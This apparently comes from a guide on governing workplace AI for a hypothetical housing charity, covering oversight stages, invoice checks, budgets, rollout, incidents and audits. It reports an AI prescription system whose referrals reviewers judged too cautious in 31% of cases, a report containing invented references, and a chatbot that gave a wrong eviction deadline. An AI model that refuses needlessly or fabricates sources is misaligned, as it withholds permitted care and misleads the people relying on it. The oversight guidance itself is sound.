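| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None stated |

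To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Nolla charges patients from $4.99 a month, and two physicians' time on each prescription probably costs more than that. The company therefore has a financial reason to leave the first stage quickly, which is why the state's approval matters.

The targets are less demanding than they sound. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, it could still be 0.6%, so even the second stage can't rule out a harm that affects one patient in 500. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be a poor basis for relaxing oversight of a more dangerous drug.

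The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with the company, keeps some protection for the state. It runs for twelve months from the launch and is not an endorsement. It also bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Few buyers could get such a clause from a large software supplier, but the charity can ask its chatbot supplier for one.

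Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, suggests that the expensive first stage may last longer than planned. Nolan (2026) reported that physicians were originally meant to review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and 10% after that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that after seven months, physicians were still reviewing the AI's work in the first phase.

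The first five months of results also show that the agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. When the AI recommended a renewal, the first physician agreed in 91% of cases, and either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97%. The system would meet a 95% target only on the second measure. When the AI declined to renew on clinical grounds and referred the case to a physician, the reviewers judged 31% of these referrals too cautious. Doctronic could respond by tuning the system to approve more. The reviewers were the company's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

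About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. A regulator can reasonably measure safety first, but an employer that does the same pays for months of full oversight without learning whether the tool is worth having. Employers should therefore measure time saved from the first day.

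For B, the charity can follow the same pattern. Staff read every conversation during the trial. If the chatbot meets neither of its conditions for stopping, the trustees may extend it to every home, and staff then read one conversation in five. The trustees approve this in writing because the head of housing would gain the hours. If the chatbot gives any answer about eviction, staff go back to reading every conversation or the charity withdraws the chatbot.

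### How many invoices to check

The finance team approves each of D's payments on a screen in a few seconds. The team gave a similar approval at the bank before it had the agent, so this step adds no cost. A full check takes much longer, because an officer opens the invoice, compares its prices and quantities with the order, and confirms that the goods arrived.

Assume that 0.5% of the 12,000 invoices contain an error that the approval screen doesn't reveal, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. These 60 invoices cost the charity an average of €400 each, or €24,000 a year. A full check takes an officer four minutes, at €35 an hour, and officers catch 75% of the errors. The largest 20% of invoices account for 80% of the loss.

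| | Check none | Check all | Check the largest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices checked | 0 | 12,000 | 2,400 |
| Hours | 0 | 800 | 160 |
| Cost of checking | €0 | €28,000 | €5,600 |
| Loss prevented | €0 | €18,000 | €14,400 |
| Net result | €0 | −€10,000 | +€8,800 |
| Loss that remains | €24,000 | €6,000 | €9,600 |

Checking every invoice would lose money even if the officers caught every error, because the checks cost €28,000 and only €24,000 is at stake. The shortfall comes from the 9,600 smaller invoices, where checks cost €22,400 and prevent only €3,600 in losses.

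The finance team can apply the same test to a single invoice. A check costs €2.33 in staff time and catches three-quarters of errors, so it is worth doing when the expected loss on the invoice is above €3.11. The expected loss averages €8 for the largest fifth of invoices and €0.50 for the rest.

The result also has to meet the trustees' limit of €10,000 on the expected loss from any one risk. The risk register covers theft through the agent but leaves out ordinary wrong payments. Without full checks, the expected loss from wrong payments would be more than twice the limit. Checking the largest fifth of invoices reduces it to €9,600, just under the limit. If the error rate turned out to be 0.6%, the remaining expected loss would be €11,520, and the head of finance would have to check more invoices or go back to the trustees.

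The calculation is sensitive to the assumptions in different ways:

- At an error rate above about 0.8%, checking every invoice pays for itself, though checking the largest fifth still gives a better net result.
- If officers catch only a third of errors, as in the flight simulation with constant reliability, checking the largest fifth prevents €6,400 of losses and earns just €800.
- If errors are spread evenly and the largest fifth carries only 20% of the loss, checking it prevents €3,600 and loses €2,000.

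The assumed 75% is also below the trustees' standard, under which D stops if approvers miss more than one in ten planted false invoices. Both figures can be right, because an invoice from an unknown supplier is easier to spot than a wrong quantity on a genuine one. But if approvers also catch only 75% of the planted invoices, the agent has to stop.

If only large invoices are checked, a dishonest supplier who learns the threshold can bill below it. The half-time governance officer can therefore spend 20 hours a year checking 300 smaller invoices chosen at random. At an error rate of 0.5%, she would probably find one or two mistakes, with a 22% chance of finding none. If the rate had risen to 1.5%, the chance of finding none would be about 1%. The sample recovers little money, but it is worth the time because it can reveal that the estimated error rate is no longer right.

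### The charity's first-year budget

The first year starts in June 2027, when the policy takes effect. The budget includes the cost of a licence for every employee, which is the most licences the charity could need.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 staff × 3 hours × €35 | €42,000 |
| Governance officer | Half a post | €40,000 |
| Committee | 12 meetings of 90 minutes × 8 people × €50 an hour | €7,200 |
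| Assessments | 160 hours × €50 | €8,000 |
| Invoice checks | 160 hours × €35 | €5,600 |
| Chatbot review | 1,500 conversations × 3 minutes × €35 an hour | €2,625 |
| **Governance subtotal** | | **€105,425** |
| Licences | 400 × €25 × 12 months | €120,000 |
| **Total** | | **€225,425** |

The eighth person at the committee meeting takes the minutes. The 1,500 conversations are the 500 from the trial plus 1,000 from the following six months, which is one in five of the 5,000 the charity expects in that period if it extends the chatbot to every home.

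Governance makes up 47% of the total cost, so a manager who presented only the licence price would understate the total by almost half. Training and the half-time post together cost €82,000, ten times as much as the invoice checks and chatbot review combined.

The total is about €564 for each employee, or 16 hours at €35 an hour. The charity breaks even if AI saves each employee 16 hours over the year and they put that time to use. That is roughly 21 minutes a week over 46 working weeks. The US finding of a 1.4% saving across the workforce would amount to about 24 hours a year for someone working 37 hours a week, so the charity would need to put two-thirds of the saved time to good use. A caseworker who saves four minutes between two phone calls may not use them in a way that benefits tenants.

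| Change in assumptions | Total | Hours each employee must save |
|---|---|---|
| None | €225,425 | 16 |
| Licences for 200 staff in two waves, as the trustees decided | €157,925 | 11 |
| Charges for B and D use up the rest of the €150,000 cap | €255,425 | 18 |
| Licences cost €50 a month | €345,425 | 25 |
| Training takes six hours | €267,425 | 19 |
| The governance officer works full time | €265,425 | 19 |
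| Finance checks every invoice | €247,825 | 18 |
| People put only half of the saved time to use | €225,425 | 32 |

The cost in the second row looks low because it is spread over all 400 employees. If only the 200 with licences save any time, each must save almost 23 hours. Governance would also account for two-thirds of the spending, because the charity needs the same committee, assessments and governance officer for 200 licences as for 400. Once it has paid for these, it can add users fairly cheaply, but this is worthwhile only if they have work the assistant can speed up.

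Fixed costs are much higher per employee in small organisations. The half post, the committee and the assessments cost €55,200, or €138 for each of the 400 employees. A charity with 40 staff that copied the arrangement would pay €1,380 per employee, and each would have to save 39 hours to cover it. It should approve one or two tools with simple rules and avoid using others.

The budget also includes both cash and staff time. The charity spends €160,000 in cash on licences and the new half post. The other €65,425 is existing employees' time, and the savings are nearly all time too. The charity could therefore break even by this calculation and still have €160,000 less in the bank at the end of the year. The trustees should decide which other spending they would give up to cover that.

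### Whether savings on staff survive the checking

Managers may be able to recover the money by employing fewer people, depending on how the hours saved compare with the hours spent checking. The margin can be narrow, as D shows. Suppose each of the 12,000 invoices processed a year takes ten minutes by hand, or 2,000 hours in total. If the agent cuts this by a third, which is the trustees' measure of success, it frees 667 hours.

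| | Check the largest 20% | Check all |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the agent frees | 667 | 667 |
| Hours spent on full checks | 160 | 800 |
| Hours left | 507 | −133 |

If the finance team checked every invoice, it would work longer than it did without the agent. If it checked only the largest fifth, it would save 507 hours a year, about 0.3 of a full-time post. At €35 an hour, that is worth about €17,700, so a supplier's bill of €1,480 a month would cancel the saving.

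The head of finance can't make someone redundant to save 0.3 of a post without losing skills the charity needs when the agent stops. He could cut some overtime, or use the hours to chase other organisations for late rent. If D freed the same share of time at a larger employer, in a team that handled 120,000 invoices, the gain would be about three posts, and some people might lose their jobs.

Checking also needs better-paid people than the work AI replaces. A junior officer can enter an invoice, but it takes experience to see that a roofer has billed for scaffolding the job didn't need. If an experienced officer costs €50 an hour, the charity's 160 hours of checks cost €8,000 instead of €5,600. If employers stop hiring juniors because AI does their work, they will eventually run short of people experienced enough to check it.

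The savings are larger when errors do little harm and people rarely need to check the output. Staff might check only a small sample of a chatbot's answers about bin collections, but a chatbot that advises on eviction would need so much review that a housing officer might as well answer the question. Employers can overestimate the saving if they count it before measuring the work that remains. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice assistant, then reversed the decision within weeks and admitted that the roles were not redundant. The finance workers' union said that calls had been rising and that managers had been offering overtime to cope.

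The charity can avoid that mistake by recording all the finance team's hours for three months, including checks and corrections, before it decides whether to replace anyone who leaves.

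## Putting the policy into practice and keeping it current

The charity's policy takes effect on 1 June 2027. That morning, most of the 400 employees haven't read it, and the caseworkers who used personal AI accounts in May still have them. The head of operations has to introduce approved tools, training, blocks and checks in an order that lets staff comply at each stage. (The charity's dates and figures below are again assumptions.)

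### The order of the rollout

| From | Step for the drafting assistant (A) | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | The IT lead sets up the assistant and adds it to the AI list | Staff can't switch to a tool they don't have |
| 7 June | Staff train in groups by role, and each licence holder's login goes live at the end of the session | People forget training on a tool they can't open yet |
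| 4 October | A web filter blocks unlisted AI sites on work devices | By then everyone has a permitted alternative |
| 1 November | Someone outside each team checks a sample of sent letters every quarter | Staff have had time to learn, so the errors show lasting habits |

The rule against entering tenants' details into personal accounts has applied since December and continues throughout. Only the technical block waits.

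The filter is being held back because the trustees had already decided to offer the assistant to 200 people in two waves, chosen by lot. If the filter went live in June, 300 employees would lose the chatbots they use now and get nothing in return. It would also bias the comparison between the two waves, because people waiting for the assistant would have to work without any AI, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

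Even in October, 200 employees will have no licence. The head of operations therefore puts one public chatbot on the AI list, for use with open information only, and the filter does not block it. Someone could still paste a tenant's letter into it. If the trustees think that risk is too high, they can buy the other 200 licences for €60,000 a year.

The order is different for the payment agent (D). The bank limit, the restricted login and the approval screen must all work before the agent prepares its first payment, because a mistake by this agent costs money at once.

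### Whether a ban drives AI use out of sight

The usual argument against blocking AI tools first is that staff will carry on using them on their own phones, where the employer can't see. Staff are also unlikely to report a mistake, because they would have to admit breaking the ban.

It is plausible that employees will get around bans by switching to other tools, as Nirschl and colleagues argue, but the workplace evidence is thin. Their survey can't test this because it included only people who used ChatGPT at work, which left out anyone a ban had stopped. Khojah and colleagues interviewed managers, who gave their impressions of what engineers did. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, gives one person's account, that of a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who uploads company information to an AI app, understands the security implications and says that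 "blocking access doesn't work".

The best test of a ban comes from Italy, where the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and OpenAI withdrew the service for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. Some of the recovery may have come from people who went back to working without AI. An employer's filter is easier to evade than a national block, because employees can use their phones.

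Some evidence suggests that an approved tool draws people away from personal accounts. The security company Netskope reported in early 2026 that, among people using generative AI at its customers, the share using personal accounts had fallen from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share using employer-managed accounts had risen from 25% to 62%. The share using both had also risen, from 4% to 9%. Netskope sells software that monitors and blocks such traffic, and it can't monitor use on private phones.

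A ban probably stops some people from using AI and leads others to hide their use, but nobody has measured the proportions in ordinary workplaces. A block on uploading child protection files might be justified even if it stopped only half of the uploads. If the charity banned AI for everyday letters, it would give up the benefits and still not know how much hidden use remained.

### Training for each role

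Staff learn little from a written policy alone. Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 ChatGPT users, of whom 103 said their employer had a policy and 121 said it had none or they didn't know of one. Respondents judged eleven statements about how ChatGPT handles data, and "unsure" counted as wrong. The average score was 36%. People who said their employer had a policy scored higher, but still averaged below 40%. The correlation between having a policy and the score was 0.15, so having a policy accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

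Of all respondents, 90% wrongly believed that the supplier guaranteed to anonymise their personal information. A caseworker who believes this may think it safe to paste in a medical letter. Yet only 12 of the 103 said that their employer required training before using such tools. The policies may still have affected behaviour. Where there was no policy, people who worried about privacy used ChatGPT less and people who knew more used it more often. Neither link appeared among people with a policy, perhaps because they followed their employer's rules instead of their own judgement. These are only correlations, from about early 2024.

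The charity has set aside three hours of training for each employee. Everyone spends the first hour sorting 20 real examples into the policy's four data classes and learning who to ring after a mistake. The other two hours are tailored to the employee's job.

| Group | Subject | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers and housing officers | What to take from a tenant's file, and how to check a draft | Find four false facts in a fluent letter |
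| Finance team | False invoices and the agent's limits | Disable the agent's login and ring the bank |
| Personnel team | Why the applicant ranking (C) is off, and why the ban includes summaries | Decide what to do with sixty CVs and one afternoon |
| Managers | Signing off work that AI helped to write | Trace three claims in a report to their sources |

The Indian IT company that Khojah and colleagues describe similarly uses the documents that software testers handle to train them. Some of the firms did not let junior engineers use chatbots until the engineers had shown that they would do so responsibly. The charity applies a milder version of this rule to everyone, activating each login only after its user has completed the exercise. Two firms found that engineers overlooked a policy stored on the intranet, so the firms displayed it in the chatbot before giving access. The charity can do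 the same with page one of its policy.

Large companies are still writing this kind of guidance. *Companies are scaling AI. Do employees know how to use it?* (Dunham, 2026) describes a KPMG survey of 314 leaders at US companies with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, released in September 2026. It found that 55% were developing role-specific guidelines on working with AI agents, up from 21% a year earlier, though these guidelines may not yet be in place. A KPMG manager told Dunham that employees still wonder whether they will get into trouble for using AI. A list of permitted uses addresses this worry better than another warning does.

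### What surveys show about compliance

Almost everything known about compliance comes from asking people, and the answers depend on who is asked.

The largest survey of employees, a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, for example by uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. Some 57% said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work, 66% had relied on output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. Only about 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. The survey ended in January 2025, so it predates many current policies.

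Staff can hide their use of AI without breaking a rule. Under the charity's policy, for example, a caseworker can check an AI draft and send it under her own name. The 57% figure therefore shows how little a manager can learn by watching staff, but it doesn't measure how often they break the rules.

Managers report fewer problems than employees admit to. Pogorelec describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Of these, 45% believed their people used AI output without checking it, 32% believed staff used AI in ways the compliance team wouldn't approve, and 31% reported unapproved tools. The questions and samples differ from KPMG's, so the gap doesn't measure how much managers miss. In the same survey, 87% wanted faster authorisation, and 91% of those also wanted more effective approval and control. These demands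 conflict only if better control means a slower committee. The charity's owner, for example, can refuse a minor request within two days.

Having an AI policy is weak evidence that an organisation complies with it. The September 2026 *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. It found that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems, and 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects. Of the 91% that were piloting or deploying agents, about half had not updated their governance to cover them.

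The survey also found that 47% of respondents knew their organisation had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). Since 98% had a policy, at least 45% must have had a policy and still bypassed governance. The survey can't show whether policies reduce such breaches, because only about four of the 202 companies lacked one, too few to compare with the rest.

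Two of the figures are easy to misread. Geller (2026), in *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools*, reports that many respondents weren't sure they could detect an unauthorised agent. That doesn't mean they knew they couldn't. Where organisations put deployments through formal assurance review, 92% found problems. The 92% appears to be a share of organisations rather than reviews, so a company that found one fault in fifty reviews would count the same as one that found fifty. Neely adds that the reviews changed decisions about deployment, which is the more useful result.

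EY (2026) presented the survey as evidence that processes and controls are not keeping pace with AI. In a March poll of technology executives, EY (2026) similarly reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. EY's page *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises accountability and control services to help with this problem, and KPMG sells such services too. Their figures may be right, but both firms gain when clients worry about governance, and they choose the questions and the headlines.

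Confidence is an especially weak measure. In KPMG's autumn survey, the share of leaders confident in their organisation's ability to govern AI rose from 57% to 73% in one quarter. Few companies could have improved their controls that much in three months.

### Deloitte Australia's partial refund

A case from Australia shows how false references can get past several people who could have checked them. In 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by Deloitte on the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a nonexistent book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, as the Associated Press reported that October.

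Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment, and the department published a corrected version. The new version listed 127 references instead of 141 and disclosed that the work had involved GPT-4o, a language model that the department had licensed and hosted. The department said the report's substance and recommendations were unchanged. Deloitte did not say publicly whether AI had produced the errors, though language models are known to cite books that don't exist.

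Nobody did the simple check of opening every source before the report went out, though Deloitte's reviewers and the department's staff could both have done it. Several common rules would have made no difference.

| Rule | Would it have caught the errors? |
|---|---|
| Use only approved tools | No, since the department had licensed the tool |
| Enter no confidential data in public tools | No, since the problem was false output |
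| Disclose the use of AI | Not by itself, though it might have made the department look harder |
| A senior person signs off the report | No, if that person reads the argument and not the sources |
| Open each source and confirm that it supports the claim | Yes |

At three minutes a reference, checking all 141 would have taken about seven hours. A sample would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. If the 14 missing references were all false, a reviewer who spent an hour checking 20 references at random would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one false one.

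The charity's rule requires staff to check names, dates, amounts and legal references in letters, but it doesn't cover research cited in reports. The head of operations adds to the rule that the author must open every source, and that someone else must open 20 of them before publication. When the charity buys a report, it holds back the last instalment until a member of staff has opened 20 of the sources.

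In *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, Gaetano (2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the organisation. An organisation that doesn't audit its AI output would have no such findings to report, so the true share could be higher.

### Handling an incident

Suppose that at three o'clock on Friday 10 September 2027, a housing officer reading the week's conversations with the tenants' chatbot (B) finds that it gave a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction notice. The date was a week too late, and the chatbot should have passed her to a person instead of answering.

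The officer stops the chatbot first, without waiting for the head of housing, and the website shows the housing team's phone number instead. Many organisations would take longer. Most respondents to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) would need several business days or longer to pause AI use if it exceeded approved spending. Stopping a company's use of AI is harder than switching off one chatbot, but the charity should still find out in advance how long switching off its chatbot takes.

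Next she saves the conversation, the text the chatbot could draw on and its settings, and asks the supplier which version of the model was running. Without these records, the charity might never learn what caused the fault if the supplier quietly fixed it over the weekend. The head of operations also suspends automatic deletion.

Someone who can give the tenant the right date and help her meet it must phone her on Friday. If she had to wait for a letter on Monday, she might lose days she needs. The head of housing then informs the chair of trustees and the supplier, and also the broker if the tenant may have a claim.

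The charity sends the tenant a written correction and pays any cost its mistake has caused her. The housing team also searches every earlier conversation for similar questions, because one wrong deadline suggests there may be others.

Within ten working days, the head of operations writes down which control failed and what will change. Here, the 300 test questions didn't include the tenant's wording, so the team adds it and several variations. The chief executive of a small education company told Khojah and colleagues that when someone makes a mistake, something is also wrong with the training or the policy. The charity needs that attitude if it wants officers to report what they find. The eviction answer also meets one of the trustees' conditions for stopping the trial, so only they can restart it.

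The same five steps apply to other incidents, with different people to notify.

| Incident | Stop | Preserve | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical letter pasted into the wrong tool | Enter nothing more | The conversation and the time | The data protection officer, who decides whether the regulator and the tenant must hear |
| False fact in a letter already sent | Hold similar letters | The draft, the final letter and the source | The tenant |
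| Payment on a false invoice | Disable the agent's login | The agent's log | The bank at once, then the police and the broker |

The 72-hour deadline for notifying the data protection regulator includes weekends, so a leak discovered on Friday afternoon leaves few working hours before the deadline. The data protection officer's deputy needs the same authority and phone numbers in case the officer is away.

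An untested plan may fail on details, such as who holds the supplier's password. In a 2026 survey of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, only about one in five had tested a response plan for AI failures (Recamara, *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*). The charity can rehearse the eviction case around a table in an hour.

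### Measures that could reveal failure

The charity chooses measures that could reveal problems, rather than training attendance and the number of logins, which are easy to count but can both rise while letters get worse.

| Measure | How the charity gets it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| False facts in sent letters | Someone outside the team compares 100 letters a quarter with the files | More than two letters with a false fact |
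| Planted errors caught | The governance officer plants false invoices | Approvers miss more than one in ten |
| Data sorting | Forty random employees classify five examples | Fewer than nine answers in ten are right |
| Waiting time for a new tool | The head of operations' log | Any reply takes more than two working days |
| Visits to unlisted AI sites | Weekly counts by department | A sustained rise in one department |

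The number of reported mistakes is harder to interpret, because it may rise when staff become more honest. The letter sample helps here. Suppose staff send 10,000 letters a year with AI's help, and two of 100 sampled letters contain a factual error. The best estimate is 200 such letters a year, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 700. If staff reported only three in the whole year, most errors went unreported, even at the low end of that range.

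Hidden use is harder to measure. After October, the log of blocked visits will show only that the filter works. An anonymous survey helps, and the charity can protect employees further with a coin toss. Each employee tosses a coin privately, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether they have put a tenant's details into a personal account this year. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether that person has done so. If all 400 employees reply and 55% say yes, the estimated share who have done so is twice the excess over 50%, or 10%. But the coin adds so much noise that the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20%. The method works better for a large employer, and the charity may learn more from a plain anonymous question.

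### When to review the policy

The charity separates changes that need a test from changes that need a decision.

| Trigger | What the charity does | When |
|---|---|---|
| New model behind the chatbot | Repeats the 200 routine questions and the 300 eviction questions | During the supplier's 30 days' notice |
| New AI feature in existing software | Keeps it off, opens an inventory entry and assesses it | Before anyone uses it |
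| Incident that harms someone | Reviews the rule that failed and the estimate in the risk register | Within a month |
| Change in the law | Checks each inventory entry that it affects | Before it takes effect, if possible |
| Fixed date | Reviews the whole policy | By 1 March 2028 |

A full retest of the chatbot means reading 500 answers. At two minutes each, that takes about 17 hours and costs €580, which is reasonable twice a year but not every week. Software can rerun the questions and mark the answers that have changed. If a tenth have changed, the housing team needs to read only 50, which takes under two hours. The team should still read every answer about eviction when the supplier replaces the model entirely.

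A new model requires a policy review only if it fails the test or comes with new powers. For example, a chatbot that begins to book repairs has become an agent, so the rules for agents apply to it.

The fixed review date catches gradual changes that no other trigger would. Over nine months, caseworkers might start to skim the drafts they once checked line by line, without any single incident to prompt a review. Some legal dates are also known well in advance. The EU's high-risk duties for recruitment software begin on 2 December 2027, so the head of operations should confirm in the autumn that C is still off.

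### Signs that a policy exists only on paper

An internal auditor can look for these signs in an afternoon:

- Nobody has refused a request for a tool or a use.
- Nobody has asked for an exception, although the rules are strict.
- Staff have reported no mistakes.
- The AI list is the same as on the day the trustees approved it.
- Everyone passed the training at the first attempt.
- The named owner has left, or the review date has passed without a meeting.
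- Managers can't describe a decision that a risk assessment changed.

Neely would ask his team when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision. He argues that an answer of "never" suggests the record is untested rather than clean. That goes a little too far for small organisations. Suppose a sound process refuses one request in ten. An organisation with five requests a year has a 59% chance of refusing none, so a record with no refusals means little. With the charity's 40 requests, the chance is about 1.5%, so if none were refused, the auditor should ask whether the head of operations is reading them.

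Blank records can also have innocent explanations, and the auditor can't tell from documents alone. The auditor should ring ten randomly chosen employees and ask each what they would do if they had just pasted a tenant's medical letter into the wrong tool. If most don't know whom to ring, the charity has to repeat the training, even if attendance was high.
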